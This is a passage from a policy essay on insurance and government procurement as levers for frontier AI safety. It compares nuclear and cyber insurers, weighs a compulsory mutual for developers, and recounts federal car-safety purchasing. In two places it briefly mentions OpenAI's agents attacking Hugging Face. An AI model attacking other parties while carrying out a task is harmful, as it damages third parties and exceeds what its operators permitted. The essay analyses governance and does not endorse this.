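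The operators also have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants and leaves claims by the public to ANI. It too employs nuclear engineers. The rating agency AM Best reports that NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium after a large loss. NEIL has never done this, but members must have good credit or put up collateral so that they could pay.

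### Cyber insurance

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. The government and the industry hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, reward clients who used them and change their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that it has done little to improve security.

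Cyber insurers lacked good information from the start. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, caused far more claims than expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

Insurers also found it hard to tell which clients were secure. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that its staff need a second code to log in, even if it has forgotten to apply this rule to some old accounts. A proper technical examination would find the gap, but insurers fear that requiring one would drive clients to competitors that ask less of them (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

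Most insurers therefore base the premium on a client's revenue and industry, so a company that spends an extra $1 million on security may pay the same premium as before. Its insurer may still require basic protections, such as the second login code, but has little evidence about which protections work best.

After a cyberattack, insurers often bring in lawyers to oversee the investigation. Some of these lawyers don't want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing, because victims could use the record in court. Keeping no record lowers the cost of the claim, but it also deprives the insurer of information it could have used to prevent the next attack. The Closed Claims Project made medicine safer by collecting such information.

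Trout is more positive about how insurers priced cyberattacks. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. This is weaker evidence of good pricing than it seems, because much of the loss fell on ordinary property insurers, from whom the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. Trout blames the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, when employees worked from home on poorly protected computers. But if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that ransomware claims had already jumped in 2019, the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

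An insurer can predict the total cost of attacks without knowing which of its clients are careless. Trout accepts this but thinks crude premiums can still discourage companies from expanding a dangerous business too fast, by making it more expensive. Such premiums don't give a company any reason to run the business more safely.

### Terrorism and pandemics

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. They continued to do so even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September then cost them $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and others charged far more for it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

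The 275-fold price rise did not make O'Hare proportionally more careful, because an airport can do only so much about terrorists. The price rose mainly because insurers were short of money and afraid. According to Trout and colleagues, the loss of cover stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft. Insurers offered terrorism cover widely again only after the government stepped in, and only then started to model the risk seriously.

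Covid-19 affected insurers very differently, depending on what they had planned for. Life insurers had used records of past epidemics to plan for a year with many extra deaths, and they coped fairly well. Insurers that cover businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled that the wording did not.

Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing a danger they know about, even when its probability is very uncertain, but bad at noticing one they have never considered. His example of a danger noticed in time is the risk that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Insurers excluded losses from such failures and pressed clients to repair their systems.

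Insurers have failed to foresee some disasters when they had the information they needed but no strong reason to look for it. Terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, eight years before the September 11 attacks, and one part of the insurance industry was planning for pandemics while another ignored them. Trout points out that governments and businesses failed to foresee the same events. That is a fair defence of insurers, but it weakens the claim that they usually know better than a regulator.

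### Why some insurers prevent more than others

ANI and the cyber insurers differ on almost every factor Trout considers important. ANI insures only nuclear facilities, and in 2020 American power reactors stood on just 56 sites. It can justify the expense of studying each one, because a single accident could cost it $500 million. Cyber insurers have many clients with much smaller policies, and an inspection might cost more than a small client's premium. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

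Competition between insurers can also discourage prevention. If an insurer pays to make a client safer, a competitor can offer that client a lower premium without having spent anything on safety. ANI doesn't have this problem because it has a monopoly on some of the legally required cover. Trout cites research on housing insurance in Switzerland as evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses. He also considers kidnapping insurance, which can attract kidnappers by assuring them that someone will pay. Only a few insurers sell it, and scholars think this has helped them control the problem.

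An insurance monopoly can instead discourage safety improvements under negligence law, where a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts often decide what is reasonable by looking at what the rest of the industry does. Suppose every chemical plant uses the same three safeguards, and a fourth would prevent half of the remaining accidents. A plant with the usual three will probably win in court, so its insurer pays little for those accidents and has little reason to promote the fourth. If some plants adopt it anyway, courts may start to expect it from all of them. An insurer that covers the whole industry would then face more claims, so it might oppose the improvement.

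Such an insurer still has a reason to bring the worst plants up to the usual standard, because those plants lose in court. But it has much less reason to raise the standard itself. A mutual that covered a whole industry would be in the same position, even if its members watched each other closely.

Insurers may also find it cheaper to help clients avoid lawsuits than accidents. Besides the lawyers in cyber insurance, Trout mentions insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims and focus on teaching them how to avoid being sued. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers as a group may profit from keeping society dangerous, because people who feel safe buy less insurance. They don't claim that insurers do this deliberately, and Trout notes that other scholars dispute the idea. A law that makes insurance compulsory would weaken this motive,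 since clients would have to keep buying it even as the danger fell.

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Lawyers then have less to argue about, and any precaution that prevents expensive accidents saves the insurer money, even if no other company uses it yet. Trout therefore wants stricter liability to accompany compulsory insurance, including the mutual he proposes for frontier AI developers.

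## The case for insurers of frontier developers

Trout thinks insurers could make frontier AI much safer, because developers have strong reasons to be careless even without insurance. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells insurance for AI agents, though he says it did not pay for his research. He used to argue that the main problem was that developers had too little money to pay for a disaster, but he now thinks, to his surprise, that other problems matter more.

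Insurers could help counter developers' overconfidence. Technology founders tend to be more optimistic and more willing to take risks than other people, and venture capitalists encourage this because one huge success pays for many failures. A race between developers makes the problem worse. Suppose five developers each estimate how dangerous a new kind of model is, and their estimates are right on average. The developer with the lowest estimate will probably release first, and its estimate is probably too low. Insurers have more reason to be cautious, since they lose money when they underestimate a danger.

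Safety research also helps a developer's rivals. Suppose a new way to detect deceptive models would cost $100 million to develop and would cut the expected losses of each of three developers by $50 million. No developer would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all three would pay for it, because it would save $150 million in claims. Trout admits that insurers would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their clients' current products.

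Competition makes developers fix faults that customers notice, such as invented facts, but reducing the risk of a very rare disaster doesn't help a model sell. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. A disaster at one developer would also hurt its rivals, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident hurt the whole nuclear industry, but a developer that neglects safety doesn't pay for that damage.

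Catastrophes are also where insurers currently do least. Ordinary business policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. The July report by Trout and colleagues warns that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Its 37 authors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they don't all endorse every claim.

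### Why insurers' power depends on liability

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent harm to third parties only if a court would make its client pay for that harm. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital and the court holds only the criminal responsible, the developer's insurer pays nothing and has no reason to ask for better safeguards. The same is true if nobody can show which developer's model caused the harm, which Trout thinks would often happen when many AI agents interact and cause damage together.

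He would make developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, and victims could sue nobody else for them. The victims would then know whom to sue, and one insurer would see all the claims. But neither the developer nor its insurer would have to pay for damage beyond the limit. Until the law changes, insurers can only guess what courts will decide in cases like California's suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

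### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by trying not to cover it. By late 2025, three large insurers had asked for permission to exclude it from their policies, according to Wilkins's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, then published exclusions for generative AI. Since 1 January 2026, any American insurer that uses Verisk's forms has been able to add these exclusions to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property.

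Some insurers have written their own exclusions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists filings by AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Philadelphia and Frederick Mutual. W. R. Berkley's wording goes furthest, removing cover for almost any use, deployment or development of AI. Insurers need not add a filed exclusion to every policy, so it is hard to tell how many businesses have lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies, and that most businesses had not checked theirs.

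Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, such as fabricated answers and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions that were on the market in May 2026. They found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 possible combinations. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these and excluded it in 20%. In the rest, an older policy did not clearly cover or exclude AI. The 53% is an upper limit, because the researchers relied mostly on insurers' public statements, and the actual contracts may cover less.

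The available cover also doesn't match the harm that AI has caused so far. Seven products cover model drift, in which a model gradually becomes less accurate as the world changes, but Leung and colleagues found no cases of drift in their companion study of 3,054 real incidents. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. Insurers may be choosing threats that are easy to define and measure, which would be sensible for them but would do little to prevent disasters.

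The policies are small. Armilla, a specialist in AI, offers up to $25 million in coverage, and Trout's employer offers up to $50 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. These policies are mainly for companies that use AI or build products with it. An insurer with only $50 million at risk could not justify spending much to study a frontier developer.

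Frontier developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance even for ordinary lawsuits. In 2025 Semafor relayed a report that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though the report's sources disagreed about the amount. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims and discussed creating a captive, an insurer it would own. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright case. Sellers adds that Anthropic has promised uncapped compensation to some other parties.

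An insurer that excludes AI loses its influence over AI safety, but exclusions could still put some pressure on developers. A company that can't insure its AI agents must bear the losses itself, so it has more reason to demand a higher liability cap from the developer or to buy less AI. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, and more than 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. Developers would sell more if insurers met this demand, and insurers could ask for safety tests in return.

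### How much cover a developer could buy

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several. All American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses, which they also need for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

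In 2025, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion claim could bankrupt many AI start-ups, though Anthropic and OpenAI might survive by raising more money. He put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year. His figures are now far out of date. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, even before it sold shares to the public. The largest policy it could buy would add only about 15% to what it could already pay victims. Google could also easily pay $20 billion.

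OpenAI is less financially secure. Its third-quarter revenue was nearly three times its $3.7 billion revenue for all of 2024, but it still spends much more than it earns. It could probably pay a $20 billion claim only if investors were still willing to fund it, and the disaster behind the claim might scare them away.

The richest developers no longer need insurers for any loss that insurers can afford to cover. They still need some ordinary policies. Trout says general liability and cyber insurance are practically required for selling to large businesses. If every insurer refused to sell Anthropic these policies until it accepted outside evaluators, Anthropic would probably accept them. But no single insurer could force this, because a competitor would sell Anthropic the policies instead.

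### What a discount could buy

If a developer bought $20 billion of cover at a rate of 10%, it would pay $2 billion a year. A 25% discount in return for safeguards would save it $500 million a year. The 10% and the 25% are assumptions. Trout assumes an average rate of 2 to 3% for American insurance in general. At that rate, the premium would be $400–600 million a year and the discount $100–150 million. A new and poorly understood danger would probably cost more than average to insure.

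A developer that can afford to pay $20 billion would gain from the safeguards even without insurance. If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, a 10% rate implies a 10% chance each year that the developer will have to pay the full amount. If the safeguards reduce this to 7.5%, they save an uninsured developer the same $500 million a year in expected losses, so the discount gives it no extra reason to adopt them.

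If a developer's founders are overconfident and think the chance is only 1%, however, they will value the same proportional reduction at $50 million and refuse to spend $300 million on it. An insurer that charges for a 10% chance makes the safeguards worth $500 million to them, even if they still think the chance is 1%. This is the best argument for insuring a company as rich as Anthropic. But those founders would also think the policy was worth only $200 million a year, and would not pay $2 billion for it unless the law made them.

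An insurer would give a discount only for safety commitments that reduce claims against it, and $500 million would cover the cost of some commitments but not others. The answers below are rough judgements.

| Commitment | Would it reduce claims? | Would $500 million a year cover its cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for staff who speak out | Perhaps, but staff may also give victims evidence | Easily |
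| Incident reporting | In the long run, though each report may bring a lawsuit | Usually |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes, unless it causes a long delay |
| Access for external evaluators | Yes, and it helps the insurer set a price | Yes |
| Security of model weights | Yes, if courts blame the developer for a theft | Probably |
| Limits on use | Only for uses that lead to lawsuits | It depends on the contracts lost |
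| Delaying or halting development | Yes | Only for a short delay |

Insurers look most useful for enforcing commitments on testing, external evaluators and the security of model weights. These commitments protect third parties, whom most customers have little reason to protect, and an insurer could send its own engineers to check that developers keep them. Insurers might even oppose protection for staff who speak out, for the same reason that some lawyers in cyber insurance prefer not to record which safeguards were missing.

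The discount could pay for a short delay to a release. Suppose a new model would increase Anthropic's revenue by 10%. At third-quarter levels, that is $1.7 billion a quarter, or about $18 million a day, so the $500 million discount would cover nearly four weeks of lost sales. This assumes that no customers leave during the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that delaying a model could harm its competitive position and customer relationships. If a delay also cost it 1% of its existing revenue for a year, it would lose another $680 million.

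Sellers (2026) writes in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026. Insurance was probably not the reason, because insurers cover little of what Anthropic could owe after a disaster.

An insurer would have far more power if the law banned developers from releasing a model without insurance. By refusing cover, it could stop the release, and the developer would lose all the income from the new model rather than just a discount. But the insurer would lose a $2 billion premium, and politicians who wanted the model released would press it to provide cover. A ban that applied only to releases would also leave developers free to use an uninsured model for their own research.

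Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and he concludes that a shortage of money isn't the main problem. This may weaken the case for his own proposal, because people who would ignore a possible loss of $20 billion might also ignore a discount of $500 million, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's current annualized revenue. He could fairly reply that a premium is harder to ignore because it is due every year, and that an insurer can set conditions as well as a price. If he is right about the founders, the conditions would matter more than the discount.

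### Two designs for compulsory insurance

Trout expects little good from a law that requires developers to insure against everyday accidents as well as disasters, up to fairly low limits, and lets them choose almost any insurer. Customers already punish developers for everyday faults, and start-ups such as AIUC and Armilla are beginning to insure against them, so a law would add little. With low limits, insurers could wait for claims to come in instead of studying the danger first. A developer might also satisfy the law by paying premiums to a captive, an insurer it owns, in which case no outside insurer would lose money if the developer was careless.

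The law he prefers would apply only to a few large developers and only to catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, but with very high coverage limits. Developers could not use a captive insurer owned by a single developer. They would all buy cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they owned together.

A mutual would help with several of the problems Trout describes. It could pay for safety research that benefits all its members. Members would elect its board, which would give each of them some say over how careful the others are, and the government could exempt their cooperation on safety from competition law. Nuclear operators set up an effective mutual and an inspection body only after Three Mile Island. Trout hopes a law could make AI developers do the same before they have a disaster.

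But an AI mutual would have very few members. If it had three equal members, a $20 billion claim would cost each of them about $6.7 billion, so they would have good reason to watch each other closely. Two members could also outvote the third. If Anthropic and Google voted not to insure OpenAI's next model, outsiders would struggle to tell whether they honestly believed it was too dangerous or wanted time to catch up. The mutual's inspectors would also see unreleased models, which no developer would want its rivals to learn about.

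The opposite danger is that the members agree too readily. All three want to release models quickly, and low standards at the mutual would save them money, at least until a disaster happened. Stigler worried that the two powerful groups in Galbraith's theory might work together at the public's expense. Here the developers themselves would be the group with the power to restrain developers. Independent directors, or an outside insurer that took part of the risk, would reduce this danger.

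A legal requirement would also give insurers a new market to protect, and they might lobby for low limits on liability, which reduce what they have to pay. A mutual would lobby for the developers that own it. Insurers have sometimes lobbied for stricter safety rules, as they did over airbags, so their influence need not be harmful. A more serious danger, which Trout also considers, is that lawmakers might treat compulsory insurance as a reason not to regulate AI directly. Developers would then have a strong reason to support a weak insurance law.

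### Whether insurers could set a price

Insurers normally base premiums on past losses, but there have been no AI disasters of the kind Trout wants them to cover. The harms recorded so far are smaller. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that use AI barely appear. Such records could help an insurer price copyright claims, but they are almost useless for estimating how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon.

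Claims records also become useless quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, insurance claims from two years ago would involve agents that could complete tasks only one sixty-fourth as long.

One proposal is for insurers to test AI systems directly, much as security companies test a network by trying to break into it. If an agent deletes data in three out of 10,000 trials, an insurer can estimate how often it will do so for a customer. This should work well for frequent mistakes but much worse for catastrophes, because the chance that a criminal causes one depends on who gets hold of the model, what else they know and whether anyone stops them. An insurer could test how much help the model gives, but would have to guess at those other factors.

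Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance suggests that insurers would estimate AI risks badly. Nuclear insurers did better, but they had only a few dozen power stations to study, and the basic design changed slowly over decades. An AI insurer would have even fewer clients and could examine each one closely, but those clients' products change several times a year.

An inaccurate premium could still be useful if it were roughly proportional to the danger. But to offer sensible discounts, an insurer must know how much each safeguard helps, and it can't learn this without testing models before their release. Insurers would therefore need external evaluators even if they cared only about their own business. External testing before release may be the commitment they are best placed to get from developers.

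### Losses that arrive all at once

Insurance works best when clients have accidents at different times, because the premiums of clients without accidents can then cover the losses of the few who have them. A fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of companies in the same week. Leung and colleagues found no product on the market that covers an insurer's combined losses from such an event, and they consider this kind of loss the one truly new problem that AI creates for insurance.

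Trout and colleagues advise insurers not to cover losses that spread from a failure at an AI developer until they can do so safely. This would protect insurers from bankruptcy, but an insurer with thousands of business clients would then have no financial reason to care whether Claude or ChatGPT was safe. Pressure on the developer would have to come from its own insurer, which could limit its loss to the $20 billion in a single policy.

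Investors, rather than ordinary insurers, could cover part of the rest through catastrophe bonds. They lend money, earn high interest, and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* notes that some writers have suggested such bonds for AI. A hurricane bond can depend on wind speed, but Leung and colleagues point out that AI has no similar measure. A model might be unavailable for a day without costing anyone much, or run perfectly while it helps thieves rob a bank. Investors also have less opportunity than an insurer to inspect the developer and tell it what to change.

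Under a government backstop, taxpayers would cover losses above a certain amount. Leung and colleagues expect this to come last, because it needs political support that may not exist until after a disaster. A backstop could persuade private insurers to enter the market, but if the government provides it free of charge, developers have less reason to prevent the largest disasters.

### Harm that nobody can insure

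Anthropic warned in its October filing that even the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes. If an engineered virus caused $1 trillion of damage, $20 billion of insurance would cover 2% of it. Anthropic could pay much more from its own funds, but they would still run out long before the victims had been compensated. No developer could pay the damages from a disaster of this size, and private insurance would add little.

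Trout suggests that the government could act as insurer of last resort and charge developers for the risk. If it thought a developer had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, it would charge $1 billion a year. A developer that halved the risk would save $500 million a year. The government could spend the charges it collected on safety research. It could charge even for the risk of human extinction, which would leave nobody to make a claim, because the purpose would be to encourage developers to reduce the risk rather than to compensate anyone.

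The premium would depend almost entirely on whose estimate of the danger the government accepted. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year. If extinction counted as the loss of just one year's output, a yearly chance of one in 100,000 would mean a premium of about $1 billion, which Anthropic could easily pay. Evan Hubinger estimates a chance of more than 10% within ten years. That is roughly 1% a year and would mean a premium of $1 trillion, which would put every developer out of business. Because experts disagree this much, a government that set the premium would in effect be deciding whether to let companies build the models at all.

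## The case for governments as customers

A government can require safety commitments in its own contracts with frontier developers, without passing a general law, and refuse to buy from any developer that won't sign. It also has better reasons to ask than most customers, because the people harmed by an AI disaster would include its voters, and it often pays for their medical treatment.

A government's terms can also protect people who have nothing to do with the contract. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, 10,000 of them to the government, which wants padded dashboards. Padding costs $5 a car, and running separate production lines for padded and unpadded cars would cost $6 million a year. The carmaker will pad every car, because that costs only $5 million.

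Real carmakers have done something similar. In 1961, after New York State passed a law on seat belts, the major American manufacturers announced that they would fit seat belt anchorages in all their 1962 models, wherever they sold them. Albaum tells this story in *Safety Sells* (2005), a history of the airbag. He was an executive at a car insurer that campaigned for airbags, and he admits that he isn't neutral.

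### The safety standards for federal cars

Ford advertised the safety of its 1956 models and Chevrolet outsold it, which led many in the industry to conclude that safety did not sell. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, wanted the government to create demand for safer cars. Under his bill, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods for federal agencies, would specify safety features for federal cars. The House of Representatives passed it in three successive sessions. The Senate passed it only in 1964, when a committee chairman agreed to support it if Roberts helped him with a bill on medical care for fishermen.

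According to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, a 1949 Act already let GSA set standards for the cars it bought, but it had ordered only equipment that manufacturers offered anyway. The 1964 law gave it a year to write its own list. On 30 June 1965 it published 17 standards for 1967 models, including padded dashboards, two independent braking systems and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. A few, such as the requirement for exhaust controls, also protected people outside the car.

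The government bought about 60,000 cars a year, according to Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*. That was less than 1% of the roughly nine million new cars Americans bought in 1965. Yet Time reported that the industry made about six of GSA's 17 required features standard on all models, which added an average of $60 to the price. General Motors announced that all its 1967 cars would have dual brakes and a collapsible steering column, and American Motors arranged to buy the column from GM. Ford planned to keep its rigid column, which met GSA's standard because Ford had set it back from the rim of the steering wheel.

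GSA doesn't deserve all the credit. Time's *Steps Toward Safety* credited pressure from Congress for General Motors' decision to make six optional features standard on its 1966 cars. Road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966, and General Motors embarrassed itself by hiring detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, its best-known critic. But GSA's list gave politicians something specific to demand. Within weeks of its publication, two senators were pressing manufacturers to put the same devices in cars sold to the public.

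The list then became the starting point for a national law. President Johnson had proposed that the government set standards for all cars only if, after two years, it found the existing ones inadequate. Senior senators insisted on interim standards based on GSA's. Johnson signed the law on 9 September 1966, and the new safety agency issued its first standards by the following 31 January. It could hardly have worked so fast without a list to copy. Nader complained that these standards merely reflected what the manufacturers wanted. He was partly right, because their trade association had persuaded GSA to soften its demands.

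GSA soon found that it had little bargaining power. Congress did not let it pay more than $1,500 for a sedan, while dealers paid over $1,900 for similar cars. Walberg (1968) reports in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* that only American Motors bid for an order of 3,177 sedans, although GSA usually received three or four bids. One senator suspected the three biggest manufacturers of a boycott. The price limit is enough to explain why they didn't bid, but either way, they could do without the government's business. GSA had evidently stopped setting standards above the national minimum by 1970, when the National Transportation Safety Board advised it to start doing so again.

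### Airbags and computers

In 1981 Raymond Peck, who ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under President Reagan, withdrew a rule that would have made manufacturers fit airbags or automatic seat belts. Airbag suppliers were already leaving the business for lack of orders. Peck believed that airbags saved lives, though, and he worked out a plan with Ford for the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, to request 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags. Ford had an idle pilot plant that it was still paying for, and it supplied the cars in the 1985 model year. NHTSA later reported that GSA had bought another 1,500 and that it knew of no case of an airbag in these government fleets failing to deploy as designed.

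Private buyers were much less interested. Ford offered the airbag as an option for just over $800 and had sold fewer than 1,500 by May 1987, even after a sales campaign. GSA's first order was more than three times as large. That order helped keep the technology alive, but airbags spread to millions of cars only after the government brought back a version of its rule in 1984. In 1987 the government gave manufacturers extra time to develop passenger airbags if they fitted one for the driver. General Motors said this concession could allow it to make nearly three million cars with driver airbags by the 1992 model year.

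From 18 October 1993, US federal agencies had to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the Energy Star standard, according to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*. President Clinton had signed the order on 21 April. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), described the government as the world's largest buyer of computer equipment. By July 1994, buyers could choose from more than 2,000 such products from all the major manufacturers, according to EPA's *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer*. Manufacturers had begun signing up for Energy Star before the order, so many of these products would have appeared anyway.

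In the 1960s, GSA succeeded with less than 1% of the market partly because it asked for things that were cheap and easy to check. An inspector can see whether a dashboard has padding. The 1966 law then imposed the cost on all manufacturers, so none could undercut the others by leaving the padding out. Some AI commitments, such as reporting a break-in within three days or running a named test, are nearly as easy to specify, but a safe model is much harder to specify.

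AI developers can also give the government a separate version of their product more easily than carmakers can. They would not want to train a second model for it, but they can change a model's instructions and filters quite cheaply. Anthropic released special versions of Claude for national security agencies in 2025, and Amazon has run separate data centres for American government work since 2011. If a government asks only for strong security around its own copy of a model, a thief can steal the same weights from a less secure building, so the contract would have to cover every place where the developer keeps them. The benefits of testing extend more naturally to other customers, because once a developer has found out how much a model helps with making viruses, it can use that knowledge for all of its customers.

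### What governments ask AI companies for

The American government's recent demands of AI suppliers have mostly concerned matters other than safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and his budget office issued guidance on this in December. Guidance from April 2025 told agencies to protect government data and avoid depending on one supplier.

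GSA has since written a contract clause for AI. *AI for Government* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the first draft, published on 6 March 2026, would have overridden sellers' own terms and let the government use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over a similar demand. A developer that limits the use of its AI for surveillance or weapons would have had to drop those limits for government customers, so the government was using its power as a buyer against a safety commitment.

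In June, GSA published a milder draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the agency pulled back from the sweeping licence and replaced a ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models. According to PubKGroup, the draft would give the government ownership of its data, bar contractors from training models on that data, and require them to report incidents within 72 hours.

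These duties would also bind companies that sell nothing directly to the government. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that contractors would have to pass the duties down the supply chain to the model's developer. If a consultancy built a tool for an agency with Claude, Anthropic would have to accept them. Clothing brands similarly used their orders to make factories in Bangladesh accept inspections. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the arrangement unworkable for open-weight developers, which often have no contract with the people who use their models. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the neutrality rules.

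The final clause took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA adopted it as a temporary departure from its normal rules and still has to go through formal rulemaking. One useful provision requires a developer that replaces a model to give the government notice and access to the new one, so that agencies can run their own tests (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*).

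An agency could use that access to look for dangerous abilities, although it will probably just check that its software still works. The 72-hour rule resembles the incident reporting that outsiders might want from developers, but it is about protecting government data and would probably not have made OpenAI report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Other governments ask for more safety, though mainly in the system they are buying. A 2023 order by Governor Gavin Newsom of California led to guidelines under which state agencies assess the risks of generative AI before they buy it. The European Union's model contract clauses, updated in March 2025, are optional for public bodies and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. A supplier that signs the full version must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and accept audits. British guidance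 from 2025 encourages departments to ask bidders how they use AI and to manage the risks themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but developers give it access by agreement, not as a condition of selling to the government.

| Rule | Safety | Political neutrality | Data protection | Unrestricted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US neutrality order and guidance, 2025 | Hardly | Yes | No | No |
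| GSA clause, June 2026 draft | A little, through incident reports | Yes | Yes | Less than in the March draft |
| California's order, 2023 | Yes, through agencies' own risk assessments | No | Yes | No |
| EU model clauses, 2025 | Yes, for the system bought | No | Yes | No |
| UK guidance, 2025 | Yes, but mostly as advice to departments | No | Yes | No |

None of these rules requires a developer to secure its weights everywhere, give outside evaluators the right to publish, or delay a dangerous model.

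### How much a government can withhold

Governments are still small customers of the frontier developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A $200 million contract would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1 for a year, which leaves agencies on those terms almost no money to withhold.

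The companies presumably made those offers because they wanted other things from the government, such as future contracts, a good reputation and friendly officials. Some private buyers may also copy the government's terms. Zava recommends using the structure of GSA's clause in ordinary business contracts, while admitting that a private company lacks GSA's bargaining power. If a few large banks used that structure too, a developer that rejected the terms would risk losing much more than its government sales.

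A government can replace one developer fairly easily. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after the Pentagon dispute. They could still buy from OpenAI and Google. But if all three refused to accept evaluators, the government would be in the position GSA was in when the big carmakers stopped bidding. The American government has even fewer alternatives than a private company, because it prefers American models and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. It would have to accept weaker AI, which its defence and intelligence agencies would strongly resist.

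### Buying together

Governments could increase their leverage by buying jointly. Suppose twenty countries each spend $50 million a year with one developer, and the developer thinks there is a 50% chance they will leave if it refuses their terms. Its expected loss is $25 million a year if one country makes the threat and $500 million a year if all twenty do. To avoid the larger loss, the developer would probably accept the cost of thorough testing and outside evaluators, and perhaps of better security, but not the cost of a long halt to development.

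American states already buy software and computers through shared contracts, so they would not need a new system. But they would have to agree on what to ask for, and a state that wants safer models may not want to bargain alongside one that mainly wants politically neutral ones. Countries, like business customers, would also be tempted to leave the bargaining to others.

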